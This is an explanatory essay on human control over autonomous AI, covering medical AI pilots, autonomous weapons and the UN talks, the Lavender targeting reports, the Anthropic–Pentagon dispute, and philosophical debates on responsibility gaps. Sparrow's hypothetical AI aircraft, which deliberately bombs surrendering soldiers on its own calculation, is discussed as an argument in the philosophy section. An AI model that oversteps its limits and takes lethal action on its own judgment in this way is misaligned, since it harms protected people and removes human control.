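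Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested an autonomous AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease on 900 patients at ten primary care sites (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 2018). It detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. It missed about one affected patient in eight, but many people with diabetes never have an eye examination at all. In a later randomised trial by Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), all the young people who were offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist in the usual way.

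The criteria support this use of automation. The question is factual, specialists can check the answer, and the disease usually progresses slowly enough for next year's test to catch much of what this year's missed. A positive result from the machine leads to an examination by a person, not to treatment. The main danger is that a patient who wrongly tests negative will ignore symptoms.

### Utah's experiment with prescriptions

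In January 2026 Utah announced that software from Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The state has a "regulatory sandbox", which lets officials suspend particular rules so that companies can test products. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the safeguards at launch. The software could renew 190 common drugs, but not pain medications, ADHD medications or injectables. It would pass uncertain cases to doctors, who would also review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software could handle that class alone.

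In Utah's AI prescribing pilot, a doctor was still approving every prescription renewal in October, according to Origo's Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The published results therefore describe software working under a doctor's review. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were overly cautious.

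Out of 1,000 requests, the software would have renewed about 65 prescriptions that a doctor wanted to look into further. Those renewals might all have been harmless, since the tests could have come back normal. But the true number of problems could also be higher, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered and could not easily notice a question it should have asked. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the doctors worked for Doctronic, that the sample was small, and that the state had started an independent review. The company's earlier figure of 99.2% agreement with doctors came from 500 urgent care cases, so it is weak evidence about renewals.

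If doctors review 250 renewals and find no dangerous errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but it probably isn't for a blood thinner.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. It asked officials to suspend the pilot, arguing that renewing a prescription is a chance to reassess doses, side effects and interactions. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that none of the five AI specialists who oversaw the programme was a doctor. The state replied that doctors were reviewing every recommendation and that the software could not change treatment. This addresses the board's concern about the first phase but not about the later phases, which are the reason for the pilot.

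Whether the software is safe enough depends partly on how carefully people renew prescriptions now. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' health records, and compared the advantages with the information that prescribers nationwide usually have. This is the right comparison if it uses actual error rates. A doctor who renews a prescription in seconds from an incomplete record may be no safer than the software, but the five-month results include no comparison group of patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

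The state kept the programme but dropped two drugs, and in October it announced three more clinical pilots. One, run by August AI, will renew prescriptions for about 148 drugs, starting with those that carry less risk. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the pilot adds better links to health records and an outside evaluation, which suggests officials took some of the criticism seriously. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that prescribers will at first review August AI's renewals before patients receive them. In later phases, they will review them afterwards.

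Another company, Nolla Health, may go beyond renewals and issue first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician will check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. Prescriptions for the next 400 will be checked weekly after they go out, and from then on a physician will check at least 10% once a month. At that stage, as many as nine in ten prescriptions will go unread, so the checks will serve more to oversee the system than to protect each patient. That seems reasonable for drugs whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling. Each prescription will still carry a clinician's name, although no clinician writes it, so if one goes wrong, the person named may never have seen the patient or the prescription.

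## Human control over the use of lethal force

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon may have to answer for the result without having known exactly what the weapon would hit, or when or where. Most governments accept that people must keep some control over such weapons, but they disagree about how much of an attack that control has to cover and whether the existing laws of war are enough to ensure it.

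### From launch to strike

A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Before launch, people decide where it may search, for how long, and what it may attack, such as one type of air-defence radar. They also load a description of that target. In flight, the weapon's software compares sensor data with the description. If it finds a match, the weapon selects that object and dives at it.

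People can exercise control before launch, by setting the weapon's limits or deciding not to launch, and afterwards, by approving or aborting the strike. An operator is "in the loop" if the munition sends back an image and waits for an answer, and "on the loop" if it dives unless the operator calls it off. Some weapons can carry on after the enemy has jammed the radio link, and then the only human control left during the flight comes from the limits people set beforehand.

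Those limits can matter a great deal. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a missile launcher. If 50 lorries an hour pass through the search area, a one-hour mission produces 0.05 false matches on average, or one in every twenty missions. With the same software, a day-long mission over an area with ten times the traffic would scan 12,000 lorries and produce about twelve false matches. A single munition could hit only one of the misidentified lorries, but a commander who sends twenty munitions could hit most of them.

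People sometimes have too little time to approve each strike. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds, so if ten arrived together, a ship's officer would have five seconds to approve each interception. Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, an interview reposted by Head Topics, that sailors oversee such defences but don't approve individual shots. He considers the risk relatively limited because incoming missiles are easy to identify and there are few civilians on the high seas.

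Gisel worries more about weapons that search for targets. A munition might correctly recognise an enemy radar without detecting that it stands on a building civilians also use. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Correctly identifying a target meets only part of these requirements. The situation can also change after launch. For example, a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains legal protection that the weapon may not recognise.

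Sari (2026) makes the legal version of this point. He divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the particular person or object. The duty concerns whatever the weapon actually strikes, so on his account nobody can complete it at launch. This is a good argument against treating the decision to launch as sufficient control in every case. It doesn't make all such weapons unlawful, because the law requires only feasible verification, and in some places, such as an empty stretch of sea, there may be little left to verify.

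### Systems that only recommend targets

Many military systems list possible targets for people to review rather than attacking on their own. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Lavender scored people by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. Abraham's sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

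According to these officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 10% were wrong. It then let staff treat Lavender's output almost as an order early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The errors reportedly included police officers, civil defence workers, and people who shared a name with a militant. Checking that a target was a man would catch almost none of these errors. If the 10% rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

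The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and check that the target met the conditions in international law and the army's directives.

The army's description of its rules and the officers' description of their work could both be accurate, as with the written procedures at Uber and NaviHealth. The officers are anonymous, but they described the practice in detail and from several positions within it. Logs showing how long analysts spent on each name, what they looked at and how often they rejected one would do much to settle the dispute. If anyone has such logs, it is the army.

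Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people chose whom to attack and dropped the bombs. But if the reporting is right, it left less room for human judgement than some autonomous weapons do. An officer who studies a stretch of sea before switching on a ship's missile defences may think harder about the consequences than one who approves a name in 20 seconds.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that military AI systems can weaken the judgement that legal compliance depends on, partly through automation bias and partly because commanders come to accept a probability in place of a legal assessment. The speed of targeting adds to the difficulty. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* repeats a Washington Post report that the US military used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000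 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate alone doesn't show that the targets were poorly reviewed, because a large staff working in parallel could have examined each one properly.

### What the UN experts agreed in September 2026

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch spent 30 days in formal meetings on the "elements" of a possible agreement.

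The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, a human would assess the legal obligations, and states would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. A weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters, including by learning during the mission, without human intervention. States would make sure that people could deactivate the weapon in time or that it could disable itself. They would also train operators and take measures against automation bias.

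The experts adopted their final report by consensus at the session of 4 September, which ran past midnight. The report is not a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) gives the fullest list of what the last round of editing removed. Delegates' statements in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a few days later, add more detail.

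| Subject | December 2025 draft | Elements agreed in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly |
| Legal scope | International law, in particular IHL | IHL only |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages as well as in use | References removed |
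| Manufacture and transfer | States shall not make or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Removed |
| Accountability | Nobody can transfer responsibility or accountability to a machine | Measures on responsibility and accountability, with practical details left for later |

The word "indirectly" may matter most, because a commander who limits the area and duration of a weapon's use and then loses contact with it could plausibly claim to have controlled it indirectly. According to a United Nations transcript from 4 September, Turkey said before the report's adoption that it understood "control and human judgment" to create no legal standard beyond existing law and not to require constant direct control at every phase. Other states may read the phrase more strictly, but the wording does not obviously rule out Turkey's interpretation.

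The December draft said that accountability cannot pass to machines, and that statement was still in the text in March, when Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed it. In den Bosch's public summary of the final version mentions measures on responsibility and accountability but does not repeat the statement. France said afterwards that experts still had to work out how accountability would operate in practice. It also wanted more work on when a system may change its own mission parameters and on legal reviews of modified systems.

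The day before adoption, In den Bosch explained one of the deletions, that of the paragraph on manufacture. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He therefore removed the whole paragraph, which Austria and Brazil regretted. The deletion had some benefit for campaigners, because the paragraph also let states keep prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that observers had called this a loophole.

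The Washington Post, as relayed by IANS, attributed other cuts to the American and Russian delegations, which spent nearly 15 hours working on the text behind closed doors on the last day. They removed requirements that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable". The December draft contained neither idea, so the experts must have restored them in between. The two delegations also removed a requirement that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack. The closest provision in the December draft was the human assessment of legal obligations, which would not necessarily have required people to look at each target.

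The definition is an advance after more than a decade without one. In den Bosch recorded that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Setting target parameters in advance doesn't take a weapon outside the definition. But he distinguished a category, such as any tank, from a specific group chosen by the attackers, such as a particular formation. A missile that chooses among the vehicles of one chosen column therefore appears to fall outside the definition. A system like Lavender also appears to fall outside it, because it doesn't carry out attacks.

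According to a commentary on the website of the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, the report's rules do little more than restate existing law. That seems about right. The United States viewed the report more favourably, praising its paragraphs on why control and human judgement are necessary and how they relate to each other.

### The review conference of November 2026

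The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with these elements. Human Rights Watch (2026) and other campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. So did Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which draws on Guardian reporting.

On 21 November, the members gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. In 2028 the group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Even so, the new task is more definite than the one the previous conference set in 2021, when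 members agreed only to consider proposals and elaborate possible measures over ten days of meetings (Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021)).

By most accounts, Russia was the most obstructive. Its procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and diplomats told the Guardian Russia was stalling deliberately. Russia had set out its reasons in September. It considers IHL fully applicable to these weapons, sees no convincing case for further restrictions, and expects the weapons to reduce the harm war does. It agrees that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes.

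The United States also opposed a binding mandate, though the diplomats said its delegation wanted a text that everyone could accept. In September it had argued that experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons. It proposed a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. This position is more serious than a refusal, since nobody can yet state exactly how much verification the law requires after launch. But it can also postpone a decision indefinitely, because new questions will keep arising as the technology develops.

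Austria had already argued that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the questions that experts had failed to resolve in three years. It wanted legal clarity, and feared that each country would otherwise interpret the law in its own way. Russia's position illustrates the problem, because if every state may choose its own form of control, a state can call almost any arrangement control.

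The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Its proposals (ICRC, 2026) would let the remaining weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or warships. They could not attack a bridge or a lorry, which becomes a military target only because of how an army is using it. The restriction fits what the technology does well, because software can recognise a tank from its shape but can't tell from a lorry's shape who is using it.

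The ban on targeting people is more controversial. Gisel argues that these weapons reduce people to data, an objection that would apply even to an accurate weapon. If such a weapon hit fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do, banning it would lead to more deaths, much as insisting on a less accurate doctor would. Russia's claim that autonomous weapons reduce harm depends on this comparison, but Russia gave no figures for it in its September statement. Targeting people also has a practical difficulty that mammography doesn't, because people on a battlefield can change their status by surrendering, and combatants have good reason to imitate civilians if that confuses a machine.

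According to RBC-Ukraine, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, like Russia and the United States, preferred a non-binding agreement, while China and Ukraine were among those supporting a new protocol or open to one. France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, so some of these governments may have adjusted their positions to what seemed achievable.

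Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions for similar reasons. The ICRC pointed out in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) that 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument. India, South Africa and South Korea warned against splitting the work between forums. A separate treaty would come sooner and probably be stricter, but it would not bind countries that refuse to join, which are likely to include some of the largest producers of these weapons.

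### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike.

American officials say the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon, the target and the circumstances. They prefer "judgment" to "control" because a commander can decide carefully to fire a homing missile and then have no way to steer it. An operator who guides a bomb all the way to its target, on the other hand, may have given no thought to whether the attack is lawful. The distinction is fair, and the officers' account of Lavender shows why physical control isn't enough.

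The word "appropriate" is weak because it sets no minimum, but the directive partly makes up for this by requiring a review. Senior officials must approve most weapons that select and engage targets on their own, once before development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the weapon will work as commanders expect and will stop or request operator input if it can't stay within its limits. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised defences against attacks too fast for people to handle. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

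All of this is policy, which the Pentagon can change without asking Congress. IANS reports that President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026 and that the new version had not appeared by late September.

### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's response

If a government can rewrite its own limits, a supplier may want limits in the contract. Anthropic's Claude was the first of the most advanced AI models to run on the US government's highly restricted classified networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use commercial models for all lawful purposes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that Anthropic refused, objecting in particular to mass surveillance of Americans and to weapons that attack without human intervention.

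In February, after negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. The government usually reserves that label for foreign adversaries. The designation effectively bars defense contractors from doing business with the company.

In the Pentagon's favour, voters choose governments, not software companies, to decide how a country defends itself. A supplier with a veto could withdraw a tool that soldiers rely on, and a dozen suppliers might each set different conditions. However, a limit of "all lawful purposes" does not guarantee human judgement over each use of an autonomous weapon, because no treaty or American statute specifically requires it. The Pentagon's own directive does so only in general terms, and the Pentagon is rewriting it. A company may also know better than its customer how its model fails, which is a reason to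 let it refuse uses it considers unsafe.

However, one can accept the Pentagon's argument and still reject the designation, because a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. The lawsuits are about whether it may also penalise the supplier.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In the summer a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company and found the Pentagon's actions retaliatory. In September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. On 20 October seventeen former officials from both parties, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, urged the full appeals court to rehear the case. They argue that the security rationale was a pretext, since the Pentagon announced the penalty on social media before producing any formal justification. They also say that Congress gave the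 appeals court exclusive jurisdiction over such designations, so its ruling applies nationwide and threatens every defence contractor.

Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons would have left much military AI unaffected. It covered weapons that attack without human intervention, so it apparently did not apply to a chatbot that helps people draw up a list of targets, as Claude reportedly did in the war with Iran.

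### Nuclear launch

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks have not produced this kind of agreement. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. In December 2024 Congress passed a defence act that made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A stricter bill, which would have barred federal money for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, did not pass.

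Agreement was easier partly because it required little change. A president already makes the decision, which would rarely if ever arise, and a country would gain little by automating it. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, which leaves little time to decide, but more than the 50 seconds a ship's crew may have. No army would have to give up a weapon it was already using, as some would under the ICRC's proposals. Each side also has a strong interest in the other's restraint, because a mistaken launch by either could destroy both.

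Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of why a person should decide. He was the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when an early-warning system reported five American missiles. He correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. That reason for doubt was independent of the system. An official today might see the same false warning on three displays that seem to confirm it but all draw on the same faulty software.

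The Lima statement covers the decision to launch, not the software that tells a leader an attack is under way or ranks the possible responses. A president who had ten minutes to decide and relied on a high-confidence but mistaken warning would still satisfy it. The statement is also not binding, and neither side can readily inspect the other's command systems. American law does not require a second person to agree with the president, so human control can mean the judgement of one person. According to RBC-Ukraine, the United States said that Trump and Xi discussed human control over autonomous weapons at an Asia-Pacific summit in 2026. That discussion did not lead the United States to support a binding treaty in Geneva.

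### Where command responsibility fits badly

Under the military law doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of a crime that subordinates committed if the commander had effective control over them, knew or had reason to know about the crime, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or punish those who committed it. For military commanders, the statute of the International Criminal Court uses the stricter phrase "should have known" instead of "had reason to know."

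Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be held responsible if an operator deliberately sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded market and the commander does nothing about it. But if the weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, there may be no crime by a subordinate for which the commander could be responsible, however careless the commander was. The weapon cannot commit a war crime because it has no intentions in the sense that criminal law requires, and an operator who made an honest mistake probably committed no crime either.

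The knowledge condition is also awkward to apply. A commander may know from testing that the software misidentifies one lorry in 1,000, but not that it will do so in a particular attack. Every weapon fails sometimes, and the law has never treated each failure as a crime. A commander also cannot punish a munition, and the closest equivalents are to withdraw it from use, report the incident and have someone fix the fault.

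Prosecutors don't always need the doctrine, because a commander who launches a weapon is the attacker, not just the attacker's superior. If a commander knows the error rate in the earlier example and still sends twenty munitions over a busy road for a day, hitting civilian lorries is close to certain. A court could convict that commander directly, depending on the commander's intent and how much civilian harm the military gain could justify. The one-hour mission, with one false match in every twenty flights, is much harder to prosecute. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but lawyers disagree about whether it is enough at the International Criminal Court.

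In the remaining cases, everyone was careless but nobody was reckless, or the fault arose from several people's small decisions. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that such gaps in responsibility make it wrong to use autonomous weapons at all. A state can still owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty.

The December draft was instead meant to ensure that someone knows enough to be held responsible. It would have required states to operate these weapons under a responsible chain of human command, train people in what the weapons can and cannot do, and investigate incidents that might involve violations. Such requirements can change what a court may conclude. The first time a weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, its commander may honestly say that nobody could have known. If the army investigates and circulates the result, the next commander who uses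 the same software near a bus route can't make that claim.

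## Whether anyone is morally responsible for what an autonomous system does

Someone may deserve moral blame for an autonomous weapon's mistake even if no court could convict them. Philosophers have debated since the early 2000s whether civilian and military autonomous machines create responsibility gaps.

### A death and an argument

Suppose a county ambulance service uses software to choose which emergency calls get an ambulance first. The county has set it to reach as many urgent patients as possible within eight minutes. The software sends crews without waiting for approval and adjusts its rankings based on how earlier calls turned out. A supervisor watches the queue and can reorder it. For a year, patients wait less than they did under human dispatchers. Then a retired nurse calls about chest pain. The software ranks her call low, the nearest ambulance goes to someone with a broken wrist,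 and she dies. Investigators find that the software had learned to rank calm callers low because they are rarely in danger. The nurse was calm because she had worked on hospital wards for thirty years.

Suppose too that everyone did their job. The engineer tested the software on two years of recorded calls and warned the county that it would make mistakes. The director of the service checked its results before and after adopting it. The supervisor had sixty calls on her screen, and nothing marked the nurse's as unusual. The argument that nobody is to blame then goes like this:

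1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The engineer had too little control and foresight, because the software went on changing after the county began to use it.
3. The supervisor and the director also had too little, because they could not tell what it had learned.
4. The software itself cannot deserve blame.
5. Therefore, nobody deserves blame for the nurse's death.

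### Matthias on learning machines, Sparrow on weapons

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its name. He starts from ordinary machines, whose operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. Machines that learn do not fit this division, because no manual can list behaviour that a machine has not yet acquired.

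One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but could not have predicted this wait. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors to improve, so a more careful engineer could not have removed them all. People also cannot read what a neural network has learned as they could read a list of written rules. They can only test it, so the ambulance engineer had no rule about calm voices to find. Matthias thought that society could not realistically do without such machines, and would have to deal with the gap through morality and law.

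In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about weapons but concluded that armies should not use them. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He argues that respect for an enemy requires that someone can be responsible for each death. The designers may have disclosed that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and blaming them for the aircraft's own choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

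The commander is a better candidate, because an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place and is responsible if it does. But Sparrow thinks a machine that really chose its own targets would be more like a child soldier, who is too young to be responsible for decisions that the commander doesn't control. The machine could be responsible only if people could punish it, which would require that it could suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy. If it could, losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, and there would be little point in sending it in a soldier's place.

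Writers often cite the two papers together, but their arguments depend on different assumptions. Matthias's argument requires only that a machine's makers and users cannot predict what it will do. Sparrow says that unpredictability is not enough, and he treats the autonomous weapons of his day like artillery. The ambulance software has no purposes of its own, so on Sparrow's account the director who put it into service could still be responsible for what it did. Only Matthias's argument clearly supports the conclusion that nobody is to blame for the nurse's death.

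### Blaming the decision to use the machine

The director did not foresee that the software would give calm callers lower priority, but did know that it would sometimes rank an urgent call too low. Many critics think blame requires no more foresight than that. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we still blame the driver for the earlier decision to drink and drive. Similarly, the director could be to blame for putting an unpredictable system in charge of ambulances.

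Matthias partly anticipates this in a footnote. He says that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts performing close to their best, does not guarantee against errors and so does not help settle who is responsible. That may be right about a particular error, but it seems wrong about the decision to install the machine, because whoever makes that decision should look at error rates.

Still, the director deserves blame only if adopting the software was wrong. Suppose human dispatchers' mistakes led to twelve avoidable deaths a year, and the software's mistakes lead to seven. Adopting the software saves about five lives a year, and refusing it would be harder to defend. If the software's mistakes led to twenty deaths, or if the director had never counted the deaths, we could trace the nurse's death to a bad decision. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, conclude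 that there are no responsibility gaps. On their view, either the harm is blameless, or the blame belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who helped bring the machine into use. The main question for them is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

This is a good reply to Matthias, who accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. He says that if a technician steering a Mars vehicle by delayed radio signals loses it in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. It isn't obvious why a vehicle that steers itself into a hole should be more troubling than this.

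The nurse's death may seem different because the software does a task that people used to do, and a human dispatcher who ranked her below someone with a broken wrist might well have deserved blame. There is a responsibility gap only if someone must be responsible for a wrong ranking even when no person made it. If everyone took proper care, "accident" seems the better description of the ambulance case. It fits Sparrow's imagined aircraft less well because, in that example, the aircraft attacked the soldiers knowing that they wanted to surrender.

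The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that responsibility depends on the relationship between people and the machine. In his view, automated systems usually work in collaboration with people, who set the goals, supervise, and can stop or update the system, much like someone in charge of a team. In the ambulance case, this suggests that responsibility lies mainly with the director, who chose the eight-minute goal and could suspend the software.

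Nyholm's account explains well who ought to be watching the software and who must fix it. It is less convincing about blame. A ward manager is not to blame for every mistake by her staff, partly because they can take the blame themselves, which software can't. If we blame the supervisor because she had authority over the queue, even though she had sixty calls in front of her, we may be putting her in a moral crumple zone.

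### Answering for a harm without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces too many responsible people, not too few. He builds on Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. If the driver shrugged and called it bad luck, he would wrong the family again. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind, even if they fully met the obligation.

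His argument borrows the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when we fail to do what we had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can't undo the death, but he can explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it.

By this standard the engineer and the director both owe the nurse's family an answer, and perhaps the supervisor does too. Someone may only need to say that they did their best and that the failure was beyond their control. A family that has received only a letter about a "system error" might value that a great deal. But Kiener defines responsibility as having to answer, not as deserving blame, so he does not refute the argument about blame. He also accepts that having so many answerable people is hard to deal with in practice.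 The family could hear a dozen sincere explanations and still not know who will change anything.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also rejects the gap, taking a broader view of responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. This view has some merit, since people can demand explanations, object to how a machine behaves and correct it without finding someone to blame. The engineer could retrain the ambulance software to ignore tone of voice, which would protect later callers but would not show that anyone, or anything, had deserved blame for the nurse's death.

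Another proposal, from Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, is that a person of sufficiently high standing could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does. If the director had signed one, the family would know whom to confront, and the director would have had a strong reason to test the software harder. But a promise cannot make someone guilty, just as a man who volunteers to go to prison for his brother's theft is still innocent. The blank check works better as a way to assign the duties of explaining, apologising and resigning.

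### Gaps that may be tolerable

According to Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but doubts that these gaps have to be a problem. Champagne replies that this position makes no sense, because anyone who understands the words "responsibility" and "gap" must see that something is wrong. He compares an unproblematic responsibility gap to a calamity that bothers nobody.

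That reply proves less than it seems to, because a word can express a worry without showing that the worry is justified. If the point of blame is to make people more careful, it serves little purpose when everyone was already careful. But if justice requires someone to bear the blame for every wrongful death, something is missing even after the county has compensated the family and repaired the software. Champagne and Königs would need to settle what blame is for, which they can't do by analyzing the term.

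Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral considerations conflict and nobody can satisfy them all. Suppose two people have heart attacks at the same moment and only one ambulance is free. Even a dispatcher who makes no mistake leaves one of them to die. Danaher notes that people cope with such choices by persuading themselves that the choices were not really tragic, or by handing them to somebody else. Handing them to a machine could spare a dispatcher from living with the decision for years.

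His argument applies to the two heart attacks but not to the nurse, who plainly needed the ambulance more than the person with the broken wrist. The tragic choice also remains when software makes it. The eight-minute goal favours patients in town over patients on remote farms, whom no crew can reach in time. Whoever chose that goal decided who would wait, months earlier and with no caller on the line. That could be better than leaving the choice to dispatchers if the county debated the goal openly. It would be worse if the software allowed the county to avoid noticing that it had made a choice.

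### The retribution gap

The nurse's son might accept that nobody was careless and still want someone punished. In a 2016 paper, Danaher called this mismatch a retribution gap. People strongly want to punish somebody for a serious harm, but when a robot caused it, there may be no one who deserves punishment.

A retribution gap can exist without a responsibility gap. A responsibility gap depends on what people deserve, while a retribution gap also depends on what other people want. If the nurse's death was a pure accident, nobody deserves blame, so there is no responsibility gap, but her son's anger still has no proper object. Compensation may not satisfy him. Deleting the software might, but Sparrow would say this only looks like punishment, since the software cannot suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses a related objection to military robots, that they would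 leave "no appropriate subject of punishment".

Danaher worries mainly about what people will do when they want to punish someone and nobody deserves it. They may look for a scapegoat, most likely the supervisor, because her name is on the shift record. Or they may lose confidence in a legal system that repeatedly punishes nobody. How serious these dangers are depends on how people actually react, which we can't determine by philosophical argument. The desire to punish might weaken as people get used to machines, just as few of us look for a culprit when lightning kills someone.

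### The problem of many hands

In a different version of the case, the engineer noticed that the test recordings included few calm callers, but had a deadline and did not fix the problem. A data manager left out patients who died before an ambulance came, because another office kept their files, so the software was trained only on callers who had survived the wait. The director postponed an audit until spring. A supervisor on an earlier shift had reported a strange ranking, and nobody replied. Each lapse was small, and perhaps none would have killed the nurse without the others.

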